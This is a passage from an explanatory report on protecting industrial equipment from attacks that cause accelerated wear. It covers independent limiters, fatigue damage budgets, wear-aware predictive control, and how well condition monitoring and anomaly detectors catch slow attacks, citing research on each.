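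Lanotte, Merro and Munteanu (2021), in *Runtime Enforcement of Programmable Logic Controllers*, designed a device that enforces such rules on a controller an attacker has taken over. They wrote the rules as regular expressions, a simpler notation than temporal logic. The device sits between the controller and the plant, where it passes correct commands, suppresses incorrect ones, and can send a required command that the controller has left out. One rule keeps a pump off long enough for its empty tank to refill. Another prevents a valve from opening and closing within the same three scan cycles (rounds of reading sensors and sending commands), because rapid switching may eventually break it.

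Lanotte and colleagues proved that the device leaves correct behaviour unchanged and prevents violations of the rules. The proof assumes trustworthy sensor readings and a physically separate device that has no internet or USB connection and that nobody can reprogram while it runs. They argue that such a device is realistic because the rules follow from the physics of the plant, so upgrading the controller does not require changing the device.

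A rule still covers only the pattern that somebody wrote down. A valve that changed position once every three cycles would not break the rule about rapid switching, but if a cycle took one second, the valve would move 28,800 times a day.

### Limits on several devices together

A limit on a total, or a rule that only one of several valves may move at a time, needs a coordinator that receives every request. The coordinator could also space valve movements 30 seconds apart to keep pressure waves from adding up, if the waves die away in that time.

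The coordinator is also the weak point. If a valve loses contact with it, the valve can refuse to move, which may be dangerous in a fire, or move anyway, which removes the limit. A small fallback allowance is usually better. Suppose 1,000 inverters share a limit of 2 megawatts per second, and each may normally use up to 10 kilowatts per second of it. If contact fails, each could drop to 2 kilowatts per second, which would keep the total within the limit without any communication.

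### A damage budget through one day

A *damage budget* caps the estimated wear, whatever pattern of commands causes it. The invented part survives a million stress swings of 100 MPa and has a fatigue exponent of 3. If one such swing causes one point of damage, a swing of *S* MPa causes (*S*/100)³ points. For the part to last 20 years, its damage must average no more than 137 points a day.

The limiter needs a running rainflow count, which is awkward because a large cycle may take hours to finish. *Lidar-assisted model predictive control of wind turbine fatigue via online rainflow counting* (Loew and Bottasso, 2022) solves this for wind turbines by keeping a short list of turning points that have not yet formed complete cycles. In practical tests the list stayed well below 100 values. The limiter in this example also counts the wear from the largest cycle, from standstill to full load and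 back, as soon as the machine starts.

| Time | Load on the part | Points used | Points left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 06:00 | Machine starts; advance charge for one 300 MPa cycle | 27 | 110 |
| 06:00–12:00 | 240 small corrections of 50 MPa | 30 | 80 |
| 12:00–14:00 | Three large changes in demand, 200 MPa each | 24 | 56 |
| 14:00–14:28 | An intruder causes one 100 MPa swing a minute | 28 | 28 |
| 14:28–22:00 | Limiter holds swings to 30 MPa; intruder continues | 12 | 16 |

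Every swing is within the part's ordinary limit. At 14:28 the balance falls to a preset reserve of 28 points, and the limiter restricts the size of further swings without stopping the machine. If the intruder sent the smaller swings faster, the points would run out and the limiter would hold the load steady, which causes no fatigue. Without a budget, the day's swings would have used 561 points, about four days' allowance.

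The owner has to decide what happens to the 16 unused points. Letting them accumulate gives the plant flexibility, but after a year of light use an attacker could use the whole surplus at once. Capping the surplus at a few days' allowance would prevent this.

The budget depends on an accurate model of fatigue. *Online estimation of driving events and fatigue damage on vehicles* (2016) gives an exponent of 3 as standard for crack growth, but notes that engineers often use 5 where crack formation takes up most of the part's life. With an exponent of 5, the legitimate operation before 14:00 would have used about 346 points instead of 81, far more than the daily allowance. And if the part failed at half the predicted damage, the budget would guarantee ten years of life instead of twenty.

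Fatigue points also don't count slow drift, which needs its own cumulative limit. For the hypothetical transformer, the daily limit could be the amount of ageing caused by 24 hours at 98 °C. Six hours at 110 °C would reach that limit.

Battery warranties already contain a crude budget for accumulated wear. *Averaging favors MPC* (2025) uses a home battery whose maker guarantees that it will keep more than 60 percent of its capacity until it has discharged a total of 42.69 megawatt-hours, an average of 11.7 kilowatt-hours a day over ten years. This budget counts only discharged energy, so it leaves out ageing while the battery is idle.

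### Predictive control that counts wear

*Model predictive control* can determine how to use the points in a damage budget well, which the budget itself doesn't specify. At each step, the controller uses a model of the machine to predict the results of many possible command sequences over the next few seconds or hours. It chooses the sequence with the best balance of revenue and cost, carries out the first command, and repeats the calculation. Designers can include wear among the costs.

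The clearest recent figures are for batteries. Xia, Schiele and colleagues (2026), in *Lifetime Profit-Maximising Co-optimisation of Multi-Service Stacking for Battery Storage*, simulated a 5-megawatt battery that trades electricity and helps to steady the frequency of the British grid. They ran it until it fell to 80 percent of its original capacity or reached 20 years:

| Treatment of ageing | Life | Lifetime revenue |
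|---|---|---|
| None | 13.8 years | £4.02 million |
| Daily limit on cycles | 15.2 years | £4.38 million |
| Simple cost for cycling | Over 20 years | £4.92 million |
| Simple cost for cycling and time | Over 20 years | £4.60 million |
| Detailed cost for cycling and time | 18.7 years | £5.32 million |

The simple costs overestimated the damage and made the controller too cautious. Xia and colleagues report that the detailed model earns up to 16 percent more revenue than simpler ones, but the gain is only 8 percent over the better of the two simple costs. The result also depends on how much the owner values future income. At a discount rate of about 20 percent a year, ignoring ageing became the most profitable choice.

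In *Model-Agnostic Energy Throughput Control for Range and Lifetime Extension of Electric Vehicles* (2026), Jiang, Tao and colleagues used a separate small inverter for each cell of an electric car's battery. They also extended battery life, by 7 to 38 percent compared with an existing control strategy. The simple predictive controller in *Degradation-Aware Model Predictive Control for Battery Swapping Stations under Energy Arbitrage* (2025) cut the average cost of ageing by about 17 percent at a similar profit, but wore the batteries much less evenly. A fleet therefore needs a limit on accumulated wear for each battery, because an average can hide a few that are wearing out fast.

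A predictive controller's calculations can be too slow for some equipment. *Safe Receding Horizon Mixed-Integer Differentiable Predictive Control for Degradation-Aware Battery Dispatch* (2026) describes a learned controller that imitates a predictive one. The learned controller took 0.11 seconds per decision, compared with 2.70 seconds for the predictive controller. Its total weekly cost was 6.9 percent higher, although the part due to ageing was slightly lower.

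*Adaptive economic wind turbine control* (Anand and Bottasso, 2026) includes a running rainflow count of tower fatigue directly in the controller's costs. Correcting the controller's internal model with a neural network raised simulated profit by 9 percent, and by 30 percent when a laser instrument measured the wind. The controller counted fatigue both with and without the correction, so these gains reflect the better model, not the fatigue count. Fatigue costs rose slightly because the extra electricity was worth more than the added fatigue. Most such work relies on simulation, but *Model Predictive Control of Wind Turbines* (Khalili-Amirabadi, Jalaeian-Farimani and Ghane, 2026) cites one 2026 controller, validated in the field by its developers, for reducing drivetrain fatigue.

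### Why the limit has to be independent

A controller that counts wear as a cost will still allow heavy wear whenever the reward is high enough. An intruder who takes over the controller can set that cost to zero or bypass the calculation. Even without taking it over, an attacker could make heavy wear appear profitable by feeding the controller a falsely high electricity price. Training a controller to act smoothly has the same weakness.

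An independent limiter can keep working after the controller is compromised if it has its own count and measurements, and if nobody can change its settings over the network. It works well with a predictive controller, which can plan within the remaining budget while the limiter enforces that budget regardless of the plan.

The count must also survive a restart, or an intruder could clear it by cutting the power. GE's relay handles one version of this problem. If its clock is not working properly when power returns, it keeps the remaining lockout time unchanged and goes on blocking the motor.

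### Objections to limits with a memory

The most serious technical objection is that the data behind these limits may be wrong or out of date. Natural frequencies shift with load, temperature and repairs, and the damping of a power grid can change within minutes. Engineers can reduce the problem by remeasuring the resonance after each major change. They can also limit the measured swing, not just the command, though this requires a sensor the attacker can't falsify. Better measurements can also make a limit less restrictive. *Regarding the barred speed ranges concretization* reports that ships' barred ranges could be narrower than the Russian rules require if engineers assessed the vibration close to resonance. The objection remains strong for grids, where operators often don't know the current damping.

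False trips are a more ordinary worry, as they were with the Aurora relays. An owner can run a new limiter in shadow mode, or replay a year of old records through it, and count how often it would have intervened. The limiter can also raise an alarm and then restrict large swings, as in the worked example, which disrupts operation far less than a shutdown.

Operators need a way to override a limit in an emergency. Owners of fire pumps would usually rather ruin the motor than stop the water. Ship rules require that a single-engine ship can still navigate safely despite any speed ranges barred when one cylinder is misfiring. GE's relay has an emergency restart that ends a lockout. Any such override should work only from a switch at the machine, because an intruder could use a remote one as easily as the operator can.

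The strongest objection to these limits is that an attacker can deliberately use up the allowance, in which case the limit prevents possible damage but guarantees an outage. In the 469 manual's example, one hot start followed by a stop would put the motor out of use for five hours. The attacker may not need access to the motor. SEL points out that a wrong valve position can overload a motor until it trips, and the motor then has to cool before it can restart.

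For most equipment this is worthwhile, because an outage of a few hours costs less than a burnt-out motor and is much easier to notice. The owner can also reserve part of the budget for commands given at the machine, and can let the machine keep running at a steady load when the rest is used up. A motor that is either on or off doesn't have that second option, so it needs a spare. Where the outage itself is the main harm, as at a hospital's water supply, a limiter without a spare could cause the outage the attacker wants.

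### Current practice and official guidance

The simpler limits are already common, but few plants appear to have an independent limit on accumulated damage:

| Equipment | Common | Rare or mainly in research |
|---|---|---|
| Motors | Start limits and estimates of heat | Caps on lifetime starts |
| Compressors | Timers against short cycling | Fatigue budgets |
| Turbines | Rapid crossing of critical speeds; counts of starts for maintenance | Fatigue budgets that restrict commands |
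| Batteries | Limits on charge, current and temperature; warranty limits on energy | Independent budgets for ageing |

Staff use maintenance counts to decide when to inspect a turbine, but these counts usually don't block the next start, so they aren't limits. Making them limits would be a fairly small change, since the plant already collects the data.

CISA and its partners' joint guidance of December 2025 recommends safe operating bounds for devices, thresholds for returning to control without AI, and points at which a person must intervene. Its sections on monitoring and failsafe mechanisms do not mention start limits, forbidden frequencies or wear budgets. An engineer could reasonably include a wear budget among the thresholds, but could also claim to have followed the guidance after setting only a fixed minimum and maximum. The guidance is voluntary, and it notes that current international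 standards for AI mostly suit ordinary IT systems. It suggests that plants can move from fixed thresholds towards detecting unusual behaviour as they gain experience.

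## Can monitoring catch the damage before the machine fails?

Few plants limit accumulated damage automatically, so most depend on staff noticing it in time. *Condition monitoring*, which tracks vibration, temperature and other signs of a machine's health, can give months of warning of ordinary wear. An attack that speeds up wear shortens that warning. There is little evidence on how well monitoring works against such attacks, because researchers have mostly tested detectors on attacks that last minutes, hours or days.

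### What the measurements reveal

A damaged part in a rotating machine often causes vibration at a frequency that identifies the part. For example, a ball bearing might have eight balls, each a fifth as wide as the circle they travel around, on a shaft that turns 25 times a second. The balls would pass any point on the fixed outer ring 8/2 × 25 × (1 − 0.2) = 80 times a second, so a pit in that ring would cause knocking at 80 Hz, which an engineer can pick out from the machine's other vibrations.

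Electrical measurements can reveal damage in a similar way. If a motor on a 50 Hz supply turns 2 percent slower than its magnetic field, broken rotor bars add small components to its current at 48 and 52 Hz.

| Measurement | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Vibration | Imbalance, loose parts, damaged bearings and gears | Ageing insulation |
| Temperature | Friction, overload, blocked cooling | Small cracks, which produce little heat |
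| Oil | Metal particles from worn surfaces, water, spoiled oil | Cracks that have not reached the surface |
| Acoustic (ultrasound) | Growing cracks, leaks, early bearing damage | Faint signals in a noisy plant |
| Electrical | Broken rotor bars, weak insulation, changes in load | Mechanical damage that barely affects the load |

*Optimized Spectral Fault Receptive Fields for Diagnosis-Informed Prognosis* (2025) describes vibration sensors as standard for helicopter gearboxes and notes that debris sensors can detect wear in bearings and gearboxes from its onset.

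### Estimating the remaining life

*A Sensor-Driven Optimization Framework for Asset Management in Energy Systems* (2025), a study of hydropower maintenance, distinguishes diagnostics, which identify machines that are about to fail, from *prognostics*, which estimate how much life a machine has left as a range with probabilities. According to the study, existing monitoring technology concentrates on diagnostics and falls short in predicting the risk of failure.

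The simplest way to predict how long a machine has left is to extend the trend in its measurements. Suppose a fan's vibration has risen from 2 to 4 millimetres per second in ten months, and the owner will stop the fan at 7. If the vibration keeps rising by 0.2 a month, the fan has 15 months left. If measurement errors mean that the true rate could be between 0.15 and 0.3 a month, the fan could have 10 to 20 months left.

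That range assumes the fan will keep running as it has so far. If an attacker increased the wear rate tenfold tomorrow, the fan would reach its limit in about six weeks, far outside the range. A prognosis that accounts for planned commands would be more accurate, but only if the machine receives those commands.

### What slow records leave out

Many plants archive one reading a second, a minute or an hour. Tracking a swing requires more than two readings per cycle, so one reading a second can only track swings slower than 0.5 Hz. Faster motion can disappear from the record or look like a slower swing, an effect called *aliasing*. A sensor that reads the 80 Hz knock exactly once a second catches it at the same point in its cycle every time and records a constant value. A knock at 80.1 Hz would appear as a slow swing that repeats every ten seconds.

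Infrequent recording can also miss commands. The valve in the earlier example moved between 40 and 50 percent every five minutes, so it returned to the same position every ten minutes. An archive that records its position once an hour could show it at 40 percent all year, just like the valve that never moved.

Vibration monitors avoid the problem by taking thousands of readings a second, calculating the strength of the vibration at each frequency and storing only the results. For valves and pumps, counting reversals or starts is enough. An hourly record of the count would distinguish the two valves.

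### The race against failure

Monitoring saves the machine only if

time to detect + time to diagnose + time to act < time to failure

A hypothetical machine wears evenly and normally lasts ten years. An attack makes it wear ten times as fast. The owner needs 40 days after any warning to diagnose the problem and stop the harmful commands.

Whether yearly inspections catch the damage in time depends on when the next one is due. Suppose instead that continuous monitoring triggers an alarm once wear exceeds the expected amount by 5 percent of the machine's life. The attack adds 90 percent of a life per year to the normal wear, so the alarm goes off about 20 days into the 60-day attack.

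| Age when the attack begins | Time to failure | Chance that a yearly inspection is in time | Continuous monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | 12 months | 89% | In time |
| 3 years | 8.4 months | 59% | In time |
| 6 years | 4.8 months | 29% | In time |
| 9 years | 36 days | 0% | Alarm after 20 days, but action too late |

The percentages assume that the attack begins at a random point between inspections and that the inspector recognises the wear. Continuous monitoring would leave the three-year-old machine with about 54 percent of its life, or more than five years of normal service. A milder attack that only doubled the wear would take half a year to set off the alarm, but it would use about 12 percent of the machine's life before it ended, instead of 16 percent.

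Few sensors can measure wear as early as the example assumes, so continuous monitoring would usually give less warning. If the vibration changes only in the last tenth of the machine's life, ordinary wear gives a year's warning, and a check every three months is enough. Under the attack, the warning shrinks to 36 days, and the machine could fail between two checks. Counting starts or load cycles can give an earlier warning because it doesn't depend on visible damage.

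In *Ensuring Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems*, Griffioen, Krogh and Sinopoli (2022) calculate a cautious limit on how long an undetected attack can last before the system is likely to leave its safe region. The owner must restore control within that time, for example by regularly reloading the control software from a trusted copy. Because restoring control does not reverse wear, a version of the calculation that covers wear would have to add up all the periods under attack.

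### Comparing measurements with a model

A model-based detector predicts each measurement from the commands and earlier readings, then compares the prediction with what the sensor reports. The difference is the *residual*. A single-reading alarm goes off when one residual is too large. An accumulating alarm adds up smaller ones. The usual method, CUSUM (short for "cumulative sum"), keeps a running total

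*S*ₖ = max(0, *S*ₖ₋₁ + |*r*ₖ| − *b*)

where *r* is the residual and *b* an allowance for ordinary error. It raises an alarm when *S* passes a threshold.

Suppose a model predicts a motor's temperature with an average error of 0.8 °C. One alarm goes off if the error in a single reading reaches 4 °C. Another subtracts an allowance of 1 °C from each error, adds the result to a running total, and goes off when the total reaches 20 °C. If an attack raises the average error to 1.5 °C, the total grows by about 0.5 °C with each reading, so the second alarm goes off after about 40 readings. The first may never go off. Accumulating errors is therefore better suited to detecting slow attacks, as long as the attack causes a persistent error.

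Murguia and Ruths (2017) explain in *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* that if the allowance is too small, the total keeps growing in normal operation and eventually causes a false alarm, however high the threshold. If the allowance is large, small deviations never add up. To compare the two types of detector fairly, Murguia and Ruths worked out how to tune both to the same false-alarm rate, then calculated how far an attacker could disturb a system without setting off either.

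Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016), in *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, found that accumulating tests limited the harm from undetected attacks better than the single-reading tests used in most earlier research, at the same false-alarm rate. In a room-sized water treatment plant, they falsified the readings of an acidity sensor, and both types of test detected it. When they made an acid pump ignore commands to stop while reporting that it had stopped, only the accumulating test detected the attack. Both tests had a false-alarm probability of 0.01. If that applies to each reading, a detector that checks once a minute would raise about 14 false alarms a day, too many for most control rooms.

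### Results from test plants and simulations

Detectors tend to do worse against attacks their designers did not choose. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Attack Detection at a Hackfest* (Adepu and Mathur, 2018) describes two live exercises at SWaT, a working test plant for water treatment in Singapore. Adepu and Mathur's detector checks physical rules, such as that water must flow when a valve is open. It had caught 33 of 37 attacks in their own tests, but against outside teams it caught 10 of 18 in 2016 and 21 of 31 in 2017. A second version, which applied the same rules to data from the plant's archive, caught 24 of the 31 attacks in 2017.

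Some of the misses were reasonable, since six of the eight attacks missed in 2016 did not disturb the water process while it was being observed. A miss in 2017 is more relevant to wear. A team switched a pump on and off, and neither version raised an alarm, although both caught another attack with the same stated effect. The flow may have matched the pump's state after each switch, so that no physical rule was broken.

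Adepu and Mathur saw no false alarms in normal operation after the second exercise. But one of the plant's valves sometimes sticks and opens late, which can set off an alarm, and they acknowledge that the detector cannot distinguish such a failure from an attack.

PASAD, a detector that learns the normal shape of a signal over many readings, can detect an attack sooner than CUSUM. *Design and Detection of Covert Man-in-the-Middle Cyberattacks on Water Treatment Plants* (2025) compared the two in a simulated water plant. PASAD detected the attack soon after it began, while CUSUM took much longer and only just passed its threshold. Both thresholds were slightly above the highest value in attack-free runs, so neither method gave false alarms in those runs. In a real plant, seasonal changes might push values past the thresholds without an attack.

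Maurya, Agarwal and colleagues (2022) refined PASAD in *EPASAD* to detect very small deviations that slowly degrade a process. On simulated data from a town's water network, their version detected all 14 attacks with a false-alarm rate of 3.7 percent. If that is the share of normal hourly readings, it means almost one false alarm a day. On the faintest attacks in a simulated chemical plant, it flagged only 17.3 percent of the readings during the attack, averaged over all sensors, compared with 7.5 percent for PASAD. These percentages are low partly because readings count as attacked from the first moment, before the process has had time to change. A low percentage can also be enough for an owner if the first alarm comes early enough.

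The best recent results come from checks that an AI model wrote. Mohammadi Ruzbahani, Yazdinejad and Karimipour (2026), in *PIA*, gave Claude Opus 5.5 a description of the same water network and a year of normal data. The model proposed physical relations, such as the link between a pump's flow and the pressure it adds, and tested each one against the data. The resulting detector is a fixed set of about twenty formulas that runs without the AI model. In the test period, it flagged 87 percent of the hours under attack, compared with 35 percent for the best older method. About one in nine of the new detector's flagged hours was a false alarm. Writing the detector took a little over three minutes. Adepu and Mathur had written their rules by hand and warned that doing so would be difficult in plants with hundreds of sensors.

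The detector did worst on an attack that altered a tank-level reading on its way to a controller while the reported level stayed within its normal band. It raised an alarm for only 19 percent of that attack, around one brief disturbance. No attack lasted longer than 110 hours, so the test doesn't show how the detector would handle a change over months. Pumps lose efficiency as they age, which may cause false alarms. An owner can remove these alarms by refitting the formulas to recent data, but the detector may then classify slow damage as normal.

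### What these detectors cannot see

Some attacks are impossible to detect from the measurements, as Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo (2012) proved for linear models of plants in *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems*. A detector that looks at each set of readings separately cannot detect any attack on the process itself, because some possible state of the plant would explain each set. A detector that follows the readings over time is much harder to evade, because it misses an attack only if the readings match those the plant could have produced without one.

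Pasqualetti and colleagues also proved that sending test signals into the plant does not help against an attacker who knows the plant completely. Griffioen and colleagues still describe secret test signals as useful against replayed readings, because an old recording lacks the plant's response to the latest signal. Both can be right, because an attacker needs much less knowledge to replay a recording than the proof assumes.

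The main difficulty in detecting wear is that the process can behave normally while the equipment is being damaged. When an attacker starts a pump twenty times, the motor windings get hotter, but the flow, pressure and current may respond each time just as the model predicts. The residual then stays small, so an alarm that adds up residuals over time does not go off. Even a perfect model of the water would not reveal the attack, because the damage is in the motor. To catch it, a detector would have to predict the winding temperature or count the starts.

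Escudero, Chong and colleagues (2023), in *Safety monitoring under stealthy sensor injection attacks using reachable sets*, give rapid ageing of equipment as an example of what undetected attacks can do. They propose monitoring only the controller's commands, which an attacker who falsifies sensor readings must eventually influence. Their method, tested on a simulated three-tank system, calculates a set of commands consistent with a safe plant and raises an alarm when a command falls outside it. But like a fixed limit, it checks only the value of each command, so it would miss wear from repeated moves.

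### Attack, age or a bad controller?

Once an alarm shows that a machine is wearing too fast, staff still have to find out why. In *HydroJEV*, Mu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested several methods for sorting events in simulated water networks into cyberattacks, physical faults, normal changes and faulty sensors. Each method received six hours of hourly records. A classifier trained on 200 labelled examples, none of them showing pump wear, mistook every worn pump for an attack. Jev, a model that needs no labelled examples, recognised 65 percent of the worn pumps as faults. But it recognised only 34 percent of the concealed attacks, compared with 87 percent for the trained classifier.

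A utility that chose the trained classifier would catch more attacks but might mistake routine wear for sabotage. Almost no method detected a concealed attack that swapped a running pump with its standby, because operators rotate pumps in the same way. Repeated swaps could change how wear is shared between the pumps.

Other recent work relies partly on assumptions to separate wear from attacks. *BALLAST* flags an attack only when a deviation begins abruptly, so it may miss the damage done by a patient attacker. Its designers have not tested the flag on equipment that is really wearing out. *Digital Twin Degradation* (2026) treats persistent deviations as a sign of attack if an out-of-date or incomplete model cannot explain them, but ordinary wear also causes persistent deviations.

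Computer records can help distinguish a fault from an attack when physical measurements cannot. Ahsan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiation Between Faults and Cyberattacks through Combined Analysis of Cyberspace Logs*, trace a suspicious value from the sensor through the network and the control software. They suspect a fault if the value is already abnormal at the sensor and doesn't change on the way, and an attack if it changes in the network or the software. Analysts in the energy industry already do this by hand, but it takes a long time.

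The partly automated method gave the right answer in four of five case studies. In the fifth, which the researchers designed to mislead it, an attacker altered a message during a real fault, and the method identified only the attack as the cause. It might also miss an attack that wears out equipment through permitted commands. If an intruder sends those commands through a legitimate account, all the records may agree, and the method would classify the wear as a fault.

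Comparing a machine's command history with its measured wear would narrow the possibilities. The expected wear comes from counting starts, strokes or load cycles, as for a damage budget:

| Command history | Measured wear | Likely explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | As expected | Normal ageing |
| Ordinary | Too high | Bad part, poor maintenance or a falsified log |
| Harsh | High | The commands, whoever or whatever sent them |
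| Harsh | Not yet visible | The same causes, with time left to prevent damage |

To tell an attack from a bad learned controller, engineers could run a trusted copy of the controller on the recorded sensor readings. If the copy produces the same harsh commands, the cause is the controller or false readings. If it doesn't, the commands probably came from somewhere else, or someone changed the controller. The comparison would be less exact for controllers that include deliberate randomness.

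Owners can also compare a machine with others of the same type. At Sayano-Shushenskaya, the vibration of unit 2 clearly differed from that of the other turbines, but the comparison did not show why. Command counts are easier to compare than wear, which varies even between identical machines. If nine pumps start about ten times a day and the tenth starts sixty times, the difference is obvious within days. The method fails if an attacker treats all the pumps alike, and the owner then has to compare each pump with its own past.

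No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested either comparison on deliberately worn-out machines. Even a good test would raise many false suspicions, because sabotage is probably rare. Suppose one worn pump in 1,000 is the result of an attack, and a test flags 90 percent of sabotaged pumps and 5 percent of the others. For each sabotaged pump, it would flag about 50 that weren't sabotaged. Investigators could use the results to decide which logs to examine, but the results would be far too weak to justify accusing anyone.

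### Sensors that an intruder cannot falsify

All these methods depend on accurate data. Adepu and Mathur note that false readings can deceive a detector, but that hiding even one pump's state in their plant would also mean falsifying a flow meter and two tank levels, and probably more sensors further along. That is difficult for an intruder who has reached only one device, but easier for one who controls the network that all the sensors share, as Stuxnet showed by replaying old readings.

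A separate vibration sensor with its own recorder avoids that problem if it doesn't send its data through the same controller or archive. The sensor also has to measure something related to the likely damage. Even a well-protected second flow meter would not reveal overheated windings. A mechanical or electrical counter on the motor's switch can count the starts, which gives the owner a command history that an intruder cannot edit remotely.

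Separate sensors cost money, and checking their alarms takes staff time. In an invented example, a utility that put a $1,500 sensor on each of 1,000 pumps would spend $1.5 million. If each sensor gave one false alarm a year and each alarm took four hours to check, the work would occupy about two people full time. An owner might therefore begin with machines that are expensive or slow to replace.

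Someone also has to act on the alarms. Adepu and Mathur leave open what a plant should do when their detector raises an alarm. If the operator must wait for a full diagnosis, the machine may fail first, even with excellent sensors. In the ten-year machine example, letting the operator on shift restrict the machine immediately could cut the 40-day delay to a day or two, and the nine-year-old machine would then survive with about two weeks to spare.
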